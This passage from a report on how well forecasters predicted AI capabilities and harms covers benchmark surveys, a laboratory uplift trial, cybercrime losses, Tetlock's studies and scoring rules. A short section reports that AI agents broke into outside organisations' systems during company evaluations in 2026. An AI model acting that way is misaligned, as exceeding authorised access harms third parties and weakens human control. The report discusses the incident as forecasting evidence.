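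The trial also didn't measure uplift for trained biologists. Participants didn't have to find materials and a working laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, as a real attacker would. These simplifications probably made success easier, while the eight-week limit made it harder. An earlier laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), can't fill these gaps because it was too small to give a statistically significant result.

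After seeing the result, the forecasters expected 7% of AI users to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The 2030 figure is lower than the 12% they had first expected from beginners without AI. They may have overcorrected, since they were predicting about five years of AI progress from one summer's low results. A repeat of the same size couldn't test the 2026 forecast closely, because the difference between 5.2% and 7% in a group of 77 is about one person.

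### The AI Digest survey of 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people about what would happen by the end of 2025. Respondents forecast both AI test results and wider consequences, so the two kinds of forecast can be compared. They came mostly through the site's newsletter and posts on X, and they were unusually worried about AI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

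Epoch AI reports these results for the five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score given at the start | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
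| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong human solution, so a system can score above 1.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median of those made after it was about 10 points too high. These errors offset each other in the combined median.

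The forecasters did worst on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a harmful ability. Some thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, and some didn't extend the existing trend. They were also given an outdated starting score of 35%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that a US government institute had already measured 45%, which the organisers didn't know. If the forecasters had added the same 27 points to the correct score, they would have forecast 72%, still 10 points too low.

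The other questions were about OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models, company revenue and public concern.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating reaches "medium" | 60% | Yes |
| Its model autonomy rating reaches "medium" | 65% | Yes |
| Its biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear rating reaches "high" | 30% | Yes |
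| Its persuasion rating reaches "high" | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The biological rating is the most interesting miss, but also the least certain. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to call that question ambiguous. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old standard. With so few questions, whether to count it matters a lot. One way to score the forecasts is to average the squared gaps between each probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). With all three resolved ratings, the average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Without the disputed rating, it is 0.14.

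A "high" rating under the old system could mean that a model gives anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat. The laboratory trial seems to contradict this, but GPT-5.2 is newer than the models in the trial, and many of the participants lacked such training. The rating is also a judgement about capability, not a record of harm, so even an undisputed "yes" would not show that a forecast of harm was too slow. Epoch AI connects the miss to a study in which, it says, experts and superforecasters "drastically" underestimated uplift. If that is the Institute's study of the virology test, the description goes too far, because the test measures a model's answers, not how much they help anyone.

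The clearest error outside the benchmarks was in the revenue forecasts. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure. Revenue actually grew to 4.8 times its starting level, and even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years had underestimated it.

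Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average across the benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, compared with 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. (The figure for OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, may rest on a result that Epoch AI later revised upwards.) These results support the view that the same people forecast benchmarks better than consequences, but they cover only five benchmarks and two consequences. Respondents also had better data on benchmark trends than on revenue or public opinion.

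Individual records show a similar contrast. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, overestimated progress on most benchmarks but predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of its staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench and public concern, and each did worst on a benchmark where he expected too much progress. Short timelines made little difference overall. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

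### Losses from cybercrime

Cybercrime is one of the few harms with a yearly figure that forecasters can predict. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. In the ninth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast future losses under slow and rapid AI progress. The last column shows what losses would be if they kept growing at the rate since 2022, about 26% a year.

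| Year | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Recent growth continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $26 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $84 billion |

Experts expect AI to increase losses, but by 2031 even their rapid-progress forecast is below the existing trend. They might expect better defences, or think that fraud can't keep growing so quickly. They may also have underestimated steady exponential growth, as people often do. One year's change shows no slowdown so far. The FBI (2025) put 2024 losses at $16.6 billion, so losses grew by about 26% in 2025 as well.

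None of these forecasts has resolved. They can first be checked when the FBI publishes its figures for 2026, probably in spring 2027, and even then it will be hard to tell how much AI contributed. The FBI first reported AI-related scams separately for 2025. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) puts losses from these scams at almost $893 million from 22,364 complaints, about 4% of all reported losses. Victims often can't know whether a criminal wrote a message with AI, so the true share is probably higher. The 2026 figure may rise simply because more people recognise AI or report it.

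The one resolved forecast of digital harm is a weak test of foresight. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked whether a major attack would make important use of a language model before 2025. The final forecast from its 132 participants was close to 0%, and the answer was no. But the question stayed open until the last day of 2024, when there was almost no time left for an attack. Forecasts from September 2023, when the question opened, would be a much better test.

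The forecasts of cyber harm in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* will take longer to check because they run to 2030. Its experts identified cyberattacks and weapons as among the five highest risks, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

### AI agents that entered outside systems

In 2026, AI agents entered the systems of real organisations while companies were testing the agents. From 11 to 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

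The forecasts closest to this subject were about much worse events. In her predictions for 2026, Cotra gave a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside any human control and could survive even a highly coordinated effort by the US military to stop them. The breaches fell far short of that, so they don't count against her forecast. She made no prediction about agents breaking into outside systems. LEAP's question about a major harm event, which closed in June, also had a far higher threshold. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its autonomy rating, but not what an autonomous model might do.

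Other people may well have predicted such breaches. To compare their forecasts with anyone else's, we would need a prediction made before April 2026 that gave a date, a probability and a clear rule for what counted as a breach.

### Does the evidence support a general pattern?

The results suggest that AI passes tests sooner than forecasters expect and causes physical harm later than they expect, while the results for digital harm are unclear. But this evidence consists of only 13 resolved outcomes: six test results, three of OpenAI's risk ratings, revenue, public concern, the laboratory trial and the Metaculus question. The outcomes aren't independent, and only the Metaculus question was about an actual attack.

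On the six tests, AI did better than the median forecast three times, about as well twice and worse once. The XPT's errors on benchmarks strengthen the case that forecasters underestimate AI progress. But the AI Digest's respondents, who follow AI closely, were much more accurate than the experts who expected the virology test result only after 2030. Some of the apparent general bias in forecasts about tests may come from asking people who don't follow AI closely.

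The evidence that physical harm is slower comes from a single trial, which measured success in one summer. The trial didn't address when AI would first enable beginners to do the work, so that could still happen earlier than forecasters expect. The forecasters' error may have little to do with AI, because they also overestimated how well the group without it would do. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science studies. The 77 forecasters might have been just as wrong about a trial of textbooks or human tutors.

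Some consequences outside tests also arrive quickly. Revenue, for example, grew to almost twice what the AI Digest's respondents predicted. A better explanation may be how much people have to learn before a capability has an effect. A customer can start paying for an AI product within minutes, but a beginner in a laboratory has to learn manual skills. If so, digital harm could follow a capability quickly, because much of the work happens on a computer. The breaches during testing fit this explanation, because no criminal had to obtain the models or learn to use them first. But the explanation is based on the same few cases it is meant to explain, so it still has to be tested on new ones.

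## How good is the record of commentators and company heads?

The forecasters in the last two sections answered questions set by other people, who later checked the answers. Commentators and company heads choose their own subject, wording and deadline, and usually nobody checks their predictions. Their best-known claims about AI have tended to come true late or not at all. But sceptics have been wrong too, and the available lists of graded claims are too small and selective to show which side has been more accurate.

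### Tetlock's study of political experts

The main study of expert commentary dates back to the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock recruited about 280 people who made forecasts as part of their work, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He collected their predictions over almost 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

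Collins describes the method in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each question offered three outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each was. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), which includes a summary Tetlock co-wrote, puts the total at about 28,000 predictions, while WNYC Studios' *the guessing game* gives more than 82,000. The larger number probably counts each question's three probabilities separately.

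Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination, and found them overconfident. He says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

He also compared them with much simpler forecasters. The average expert did only slightly better than a rule that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and slightly worse than rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Specialists did about as well as professionals forecasting outside their own field, but they easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, which Collins says people rarely mention. Collins also cites the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and offered only plausible answers. Experts got no credit for knowing that implausible outcomes wouldn't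 happen, so the study probably understates how much they know.

Good forecasters differed from bad ones most clearly in how they thought. Tetlock called the worse group hedgehogs, because they knew one big thing and applied it everywhere. The better group were foxes, who drew on many ideas and distrusted grand theories. The hedgehogs did worse than the one-in-three rule and learned less from their mistakes. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that after a failed forecast, hedgehogs changed their views by 19% of the amount that probability theory required and foxes by 59%. If the evidence should have cut someone's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical hedgehog would have stopped at about 74% and a typical fox at about 62%. After a success, hedgehogs moved by 80% of the required amount and foxes by 60%.

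Overconfident experts also got more media attention. In the Wharton interview, Tetlock says producers prefer them because a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia makes better television than one who thinks things will probably stay as they are. In the book's first chapter, which Barnes & Noble's *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* reprints, he describes "a perversely inverse relationship" between the signs of good judgement and the qualities the media value. If broadcasters tend to pick worse forecasters, this relationship can arise without fame making anyone's judgement worse.

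### How far the study applies to AI

The finding about confidence and fame probably applies to AI too, because journalists who cover AI face the same choice of guests. Some AI hedgehogs are sure that more computing power will take current methods to AGI, and others are equally sure that language models are a dead end. In Tetlock's study, extreme optimists and extreme pessimists both forecast worse than moderates.

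His finding that experts predict too much change is harder to apply to AI. In politics, governments usually survive and wars usually don't break out, so a forecaster does well by predicting no change. But in the 2022 tournament and the Hypermind contest, forecasters mostly predicted too little change on AI benchmarks. A commentator's good record on AI therefore means little unless their predictions were more accurate than assuming the recent trend would continue.

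Company heads also know and control things that Tetlock's experts didn't. Dario Amodei can see Anthropic's models before they go on sale and has a say in how much of the company's code they write. That should make him better than an outsider at forecasting Anthropic's own use of AI. But he needs investors, staff and customers to believe in the company's future, whereas Tetlock's experts answered anonymously and had nothing to sell. Company heads' public claims may well be less accurate than the forecasts Tetlock scored for that reason.

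### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

The best-known study of AI commentary reached a similar conclusion on weaker evidence. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range, or the year for a 50% chance if the person had given one. If someone predicted only a system somewhat below or above human level, he used that date unchanged. He had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean that thirty years was the expected date or the end of a range.

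The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing. They also found no support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive at about the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the person's expected death.

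Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Five people, including futurist Ray Kurzweil and roboticist Rodney Brooks, therefore counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

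AI Impacts, where Grace worked, had already sorted the predictions by who had made them. It had also removed duplicates and survey results and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives these medians for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | People | Median date for human-level AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
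| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

The groups did differ, although two of them are tiny. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the 18-year gap between the two kinds of researcher has at least two possible explanations. People who work on AGI may know more about it, or only people who were already optimistic may have chosen to work on it. Neither comparison shows whose dates are accurate.

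The cluster of predictions around 20 years ahead partly held up when Armstrong recounted them for Grace. In the recount, 36% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, but the share was only 27% among AI researchers outside AGI. The 10-to-25-year window is also about 50% wider than the original one, which makes the 36% less striking. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* calls the evidence for a 20-year habit weak and sees little sign that bias causes it. Someone who honestly thinks a problem is hard but solvable might well say 20 years. The median date in the original data is 2030, so many of the predicted dates haven't arrived yet.

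AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered a date in public tended to give an earlier one than similar people gave in surveys. The gap was typically about a decade, although in one comparison the survey date was two years earlier and in another it was 23 years later. The public dates may be earlier because people with a surprising date have more reason to announce it.

### Seven claims that have come due

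Most of the wording and verdicts below come from two sources. *2025 in ai predictions* is a yearly list in which Jessica Taylor (jessicata) grades other people's claims along with her own. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is from the tracking site AI Forecast Ledger. The first four people in the table expected fast progress, and the last three expected slower progress.

| Who and when | Claim | Outcome |
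| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016 | Deep learning will "do better than radiologists" within five years, so stop training them | US radiologists increased by 17.3% from 2014 to 2023 |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | False on most readings |
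| Julian Schrittwieser, AI researcher, 2025 | Models will work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 | Depends on the success rate required |
| Gary Marcus, AI critic, 2025 | No system will do more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025 | Correct |
| Jessica Taylor, 2023 | In 2025, AI will probably still fail word puzzles that people find easy | False, by her own account |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Bet against AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 | AI did so in July 2025 |

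Hinton's claim is the most famous failure, but the number of radiologists is a poor test of it. He predicted when AI would read scans better than radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger grades him on whether AI displaced them, which depends on hospitals, regulators and how much other work radiologists do. The number of radiologists shows that his advice to stop training them was bad, but not whether AI could read scans better than they could in 2021.

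A claim about dangerous AI has the same problem. In 2025 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote that AI capable of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths would seemingly arrive that year. Jessicata grades this "likely false" because she sees no strong sign of it. But a capability can exist before anyone uses it to do harm. The evidence from 2025 is mixed, so "unknown" seems a fairer grade. A model outperformed most expert virologists on a written test, but beginners with AI did little better in the laboratory than beginners without it.

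Amodei got the date wrong but was closer on the direction. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and covers only one company, which is probably among the heaviest users of AI. It suggests that Amodei's forecast was at least several months early even there. A forecast that the share at Anthropic would stay below 10% would have been further off.

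Whether Schrittwieser's claim was right depends on how reliable the work has to be. METR's 50% time horizon for Mythos was at least 16 hours by May 2026, twice what he predicted, but its 80% horizon was only 3.1 hours. The 80% horizon matters more to an employer who needs dependable work. METR also tests mainly software tasks, so neither figure measures a full day of general office work.

Marcus's claim was cautious and easy to check, and it held up. The tasks came from a bet between him and Brundage. One was to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, and a reader of jessicata's list argued that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could probably do it. Even counting that task, the total would have stayed well below five.

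Taylor made the opposite error. In 2023 she gave the example of a puzzle that asks for 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and two others three times in a row. She expected AI to solve that exact puzzle but still fail similar ones, and she says she underestimated what reasoning models would add. Christiano lost his bet on the gold medal to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. AI Forecast Ledger credits Yudkowsky with a successful prediction, but the bet shows only that he thought the gold medal more likely than Christiano did. Both may have thought it unlikely.

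### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is easier to check than most commentary because it dates a sequence of events. Its authors judged that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later put the figure closer to 75%. An event that the scenario places two years after publication would take a little over three years at 65% of the pace, or two years and eight months at 75%.

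The authors deserve credit for publishing a grade that showed they had predicted faster progress than occurred. But people who grade their own work choose which predictions to count and how to combine very different ones into a single percentage. "Right direction, slower pace" also resembles one of seven excuses that LeCompte lists from Tetlock's book: that the forecast was correct but the timing was off. The first year also tested the easier part of the scenario. Later events depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research, and the pace in 2025 is weak evidence about whether it will.

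The authors' median forecast was later than the year in the title. Jessicata records 2028 as their rough median for a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the best engineers at every coding task and is much faster and cheaper. Later in 2025, one of the authors, Eli Lifland, ran a model with his own median inputs and got May 2031 for an automated coder.

Tetlock found that detailed scenarios can mislead even careful people. He asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, then asked for the probabilities of many specific ways events might unfold. These should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 158%. Foxes, usually the better forecasters, reached 209%. Imagining an outcome in detail made it seem more likely, and *AI 2027* may have the same effect on its readers.

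### Why these records are hard to compare

Some claims are too vague to grade. AI Forecast Ledger marks Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as wrong for saying that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, but a company that had started paying for a coding agent might say he was right. Specialists also disagree about what "human-level AI" means. When an interviewer asked two AI researchers about it, Pei Wang took the phrase to mean a system that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, while Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do about 80% of human jobs.

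Most claims also lack a probability. Jessicata grades 11 claims about 2025, and only one came with a probability. Aidan McLau, a commentator on X, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. One failure at 60% is unremarkable, but McLau could build a record by making more forecasts with probabilities. Musk's "probably" is harder to score because it could mean 55% or 95%.

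The lists are also selective. Nine of the 11 claims on jessicata's list failed, eight of them because they predicted too much, but she warns that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect striking progress. AI Forecast Ledger describes its entries as the "loudest" predictions. All five of its settled claims predicted fast progress, and only one came true. Bold claims about fast progress can be expected to fail often, and their low success rate can't show that sceptics do better.

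Short deadlines favour sceptics at first. If one person predicts every January that AGI will arrive that year and another predicts that it won't, the sceptic will be right every year until it arrives. The sceptic will then have a long record of success but will have given no warning. Longer forecasts can't be proved right for years. AI Forecast Ledger lists one by Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, that human-level AI is a decade away.

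Both sides also gain from their positions. Predicting an early date helps a company raise money and recruit staff, and it can help a safety group attract donations. A well-known sceptic may have readers who value that scepticism, and would lose face by changing position. These interests are a good reason to prefer forecasts from people without them, though they don't make anyone wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

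Failed forecasts do little harm to the people who make them because, as LeCompte reports from Tetlock's book, the public rarely has the time or means to check them. Experts who did face a failure often called it a near miss, an excuse they seldom accepted from rivals. Near misses do occur in AI forecasting. In 2025 the forecaster Peter Wildeford called it very likely that data centres of at least one gigawatt would be fully operational before mid-2026. In September 2026, the largest in Epoch AI's ranking of AI data centres was about 946 megawatts. His forecast was wrong on its own terms, but it was far more informative than most of those above.

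### Turning a claim into a question

Amodei's claim about code shows how much a scorable question has to add. Readers of jessicata's list disagreed about whether "the code" meant every line written anywhere, the code merged at large technology companies, or only economically useful code. They also disagreed about whether Anthropic was a fair test. One workable version would be:

*In September 2025, did AI write at least 90% of the new lines of code merged into Anthropic's software, leaving out lines produced by ordinary scripts? An independent auditor's count decides. If there is none by March 2026, the question is void.*

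This question specifies whose code counts, how and when to count it, and who decides. It is narrower than what Amodei probably meant, so a second question about several other companies would be useful. The auditor matters because a company that reported its own figures could avoid a bad result by not publishing them.

Amodei would also have to give a probability. If he had said 90% and the answer was no, the squared gap between forecast and outcome would be 0.81, a very poor score. If he had said 30%, it would be 0.09, which is good. His original sentence can't be scored because it gave no probability, though it sounds closer to 90%.

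Asking about several thresholds and dates would make the comparison fairer. Suppose a sceptic had given a 5% chance both to the outcome in the September question and to AI writing at least half of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, while Amodei had been confident of both. She would have scored better than him on the first and, if Anthropic's own figure is right, much worse on the second.

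## Does scoring forecasts make them better?

Past scores are a fairly good guide to who will forecast well, and people forecast somewhat more accurately when they know someone will score them. There is less evidence that seeing their own scores teaches them to forecast better. Nearly all the research uses questions that resolve within about a year, but the most important questions about AI harm resolve late, rarely or never.

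### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The *Brier score*, the most common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared gap between a person's stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes. (Some researchers add the squared gap for "no" as well, which doubles every score.)

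The *logarithmic score* depends only on the probability x that the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is −ln x, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 4.61 for 1%, and infinite for 0%.

Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters expect to score best by stating the probability they believe. To prove this for the Brier score, suppose someone believes that an event has probability q but states p.

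1. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².
2. Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q).
3. The derivative is negative below q, zero at p = q and positive above q, so the expected score is lowest at p = q.

Someone who believes 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%.

Some natural-looking scores don't have this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that scores people by the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. The chance that a die lands on a particular number is about 17%, but under this rule an answer of 5% scores better on average than the true figure.

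Adjusting a proper score can also spoil it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) analyses a Brier score multiplied by the share of a question's life in which the person took part. If a 100-day question closes after ten days because the event has happened, people who forecast in those ten days count as having taken part throughout. If the question runs its full length, the same ten days count for a tenth. Imagine a forecaster who takes part only in the first ten days, and who sees a 3% chance of the event in that time and none afterwards. Her error counts ten times as much if the event happens, so her best answer is

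0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.1 × 0.97) ≈ 24%.

A question such as "Will AI cause a disaster by 2030?" has this form, because only a disaster can close it early.

### What a Brier score combines

A Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination with the difficulty of the questions. To separate them, researchers group a person's forecasts by stated probability and compare each group with what happened:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty.

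Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and how often events happened overall. Base uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

The table applies this to the three imaginary forecasters from the first section. Dina always said 50%, Emil said 80% or 20%, and Fay said 40% for the events that happened and 5% for the rest.

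| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dina | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Emil | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Fay | 0.181 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.181 |

Emil has the best score, but Fay may be the most useful forecaster. Anyone who knew her record could read her "40%" as "yes" and her "5%" as "no" and make no mistakes, which the total score alone doesn't show.

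Base uncertainty also makes it hard to compare scores on different sets of questions. If one in 100 of the events happens, a person who always says 1% scores 0.0099 without being able to tell which events are more likely. That looks far better than Emil's 0.16, but only because the questions were easier.

### Why the choice of score matters for rare harms

The XPT's forecasts of Olympiad gold by 2025 (2.3% from superforecasters, 8.6% from experts) show how the two rules work. If we treat this as a yes-or-no question, the scores are:

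| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 | −ln 0.023 = 3.77 |
| Experts | (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 | −ln 0.086 = 2.45 |

The experts did better on both measures. If AI had failed, the Brier scores would have been about 0.0005 for the superforecasters and 0.007 for the experts. The superforecasters would need about 17 such failures to make up for their worse score on this one success.

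The two rules can disagree about rarer events. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance. One forecaster says 0.01%, a hundred times too low, and another says 3%, three times too high. The table shows how much worse each would score, on average, than someone who said 1%.

| Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 3% | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

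The forecaster who nearly dismissed the disaster does better on the Brier score by a factor of four, and the other does better on the logarithmic score by about the same factor. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that the Brier score depends on the absolute size of an error and the logarithmic score on its relative size. For an event with a true chance below 50%, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast more than twice the true figure.

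*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. This is the case for severe harms, since a government might prepare for a 1% risk of a million deaths but ignore a 0.01% risk. But a few surprising events can dominate the total score, and one forecast of zero can ruin a good record if the event happens. The choice of scoring rule can also change which forecasters look skilled. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers find that conclusions about forecasts of world events vary greatly from one proper rule to another, so organisers should choose the rule before they see the results.

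### Scores as a way to find good forecasters

A randomised experiment gives some idea of how well a past record predicts accuracy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities less than four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They put the same questions to 17 superforecasters from IARPA's earlier tournament. The typical superforecaster was 0.34 standard deviations more accurate than the typical online participant competing for a similar prize.

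The superforecasters earned $25 rather than $5 and spent a median of 135 minutes on the survey rather than 41. Their earlier scores may have reflected effort as much as better judgement. The difference may not matter to someone who just wants accurate forecasts, but some of the superforecasters' advantage could disappear if they had to answer quickly.

Raw scores also depend on which questions people choose and when they answer. Forecasting an election the day before is easier than forecasting it a year ahead. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* proposes a statistical model of skill that accounts for the timing of each forecast, including updates.

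### Learning from past scores

Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who learn from feedback. They give probabilities of rain every day, find out the next day whether it rained, and are known for good calibration. But they also have computer models and long weather records, so it's unclear how much of their calibration comes from feedback.

According to *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a 1994 study of 192 people found that a graphical display of how a probability would be scored improved both calibration and accuracy. The display showed the possible consequences of an answer, so the result supports explaining the score to people, but it isn't evidence that they learn from their mistakes.

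In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of a training app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration in under half an hour of use. The study tested a training programme, and feedback may be only one part of it.

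Practice in tournaments seems to help too. *Research summary prediction polling* reports that forecasters became more accurate over time, with or without training. They may have improved because they saw their results, became more experienced at finding information, or learned more about the subjects. Separating the effect of seeing results from the other two would require a comparison with similar people who practised without seeing theirs.

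*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of scoring methods, describes an experiment in which people reported their own coin flips and dice rolls and earned more for certain results. Telling them that an algorithm could detect truthful answers reduced the bias in their reports, but giving them feedback through a running score made little further difference. This is only weak evidence against feedback in forecasting, because lying about a coin flip is a different problem from misjudging a probability.

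### How accountability changes forecasts

People may forecast differently because they know that someone will check their accuracy. Karger and colleagues tested this by telling 423 of the online participants that the five most accurate would each win $100, and another 433 that five winners would be chosen at random. The first group was more accurate by 0.19 standard deviations at the median and spent about four minutes longer on the survey. Nobody saw a score before finishing, so feedback can't explain the difference.

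Extra effort is a likely reason. In another experiment that Lehmann describes, people had to work out which of two boxes of marbles was the correct one. They could do unpaid tasks to draw marbles from the correct box as clues. People whose pay depended on answering correctly did the most tasks, people on a flat fee did the fewest, and those who did more tasks guessed more accurately.

A larger experiment ran for ten months during IARPA's tournament, in 2014 and 2015. Its 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions. They received the same training, and researchers then judged some on accuracy, some on the quality of their reasoning and effort, and some on an equal mix. On the doubled Brier scale, where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.50, forecasts averaged 0.28 in the accuracy group, 0.30 in the mixed group and 0.33 in the reasoning group.

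The gap between the accuracy and reasoning groups was 0.23 standard deviations, and it grew during the year. It was smaller for individual forecasters than for the groups' averages. People judged on their reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after reading 10.6% of them, compared with 8.2% of the accuracy group's explanations, but each change improved accuracy by about the same amount.

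The researchers also compared people judged on accuracy with people who had no accountability, who scored 0.41. This gap is larger, at 0.49 standard deviations, but less reliable, because the two groups were not well matched and the people without accountability also had no training or feedback.

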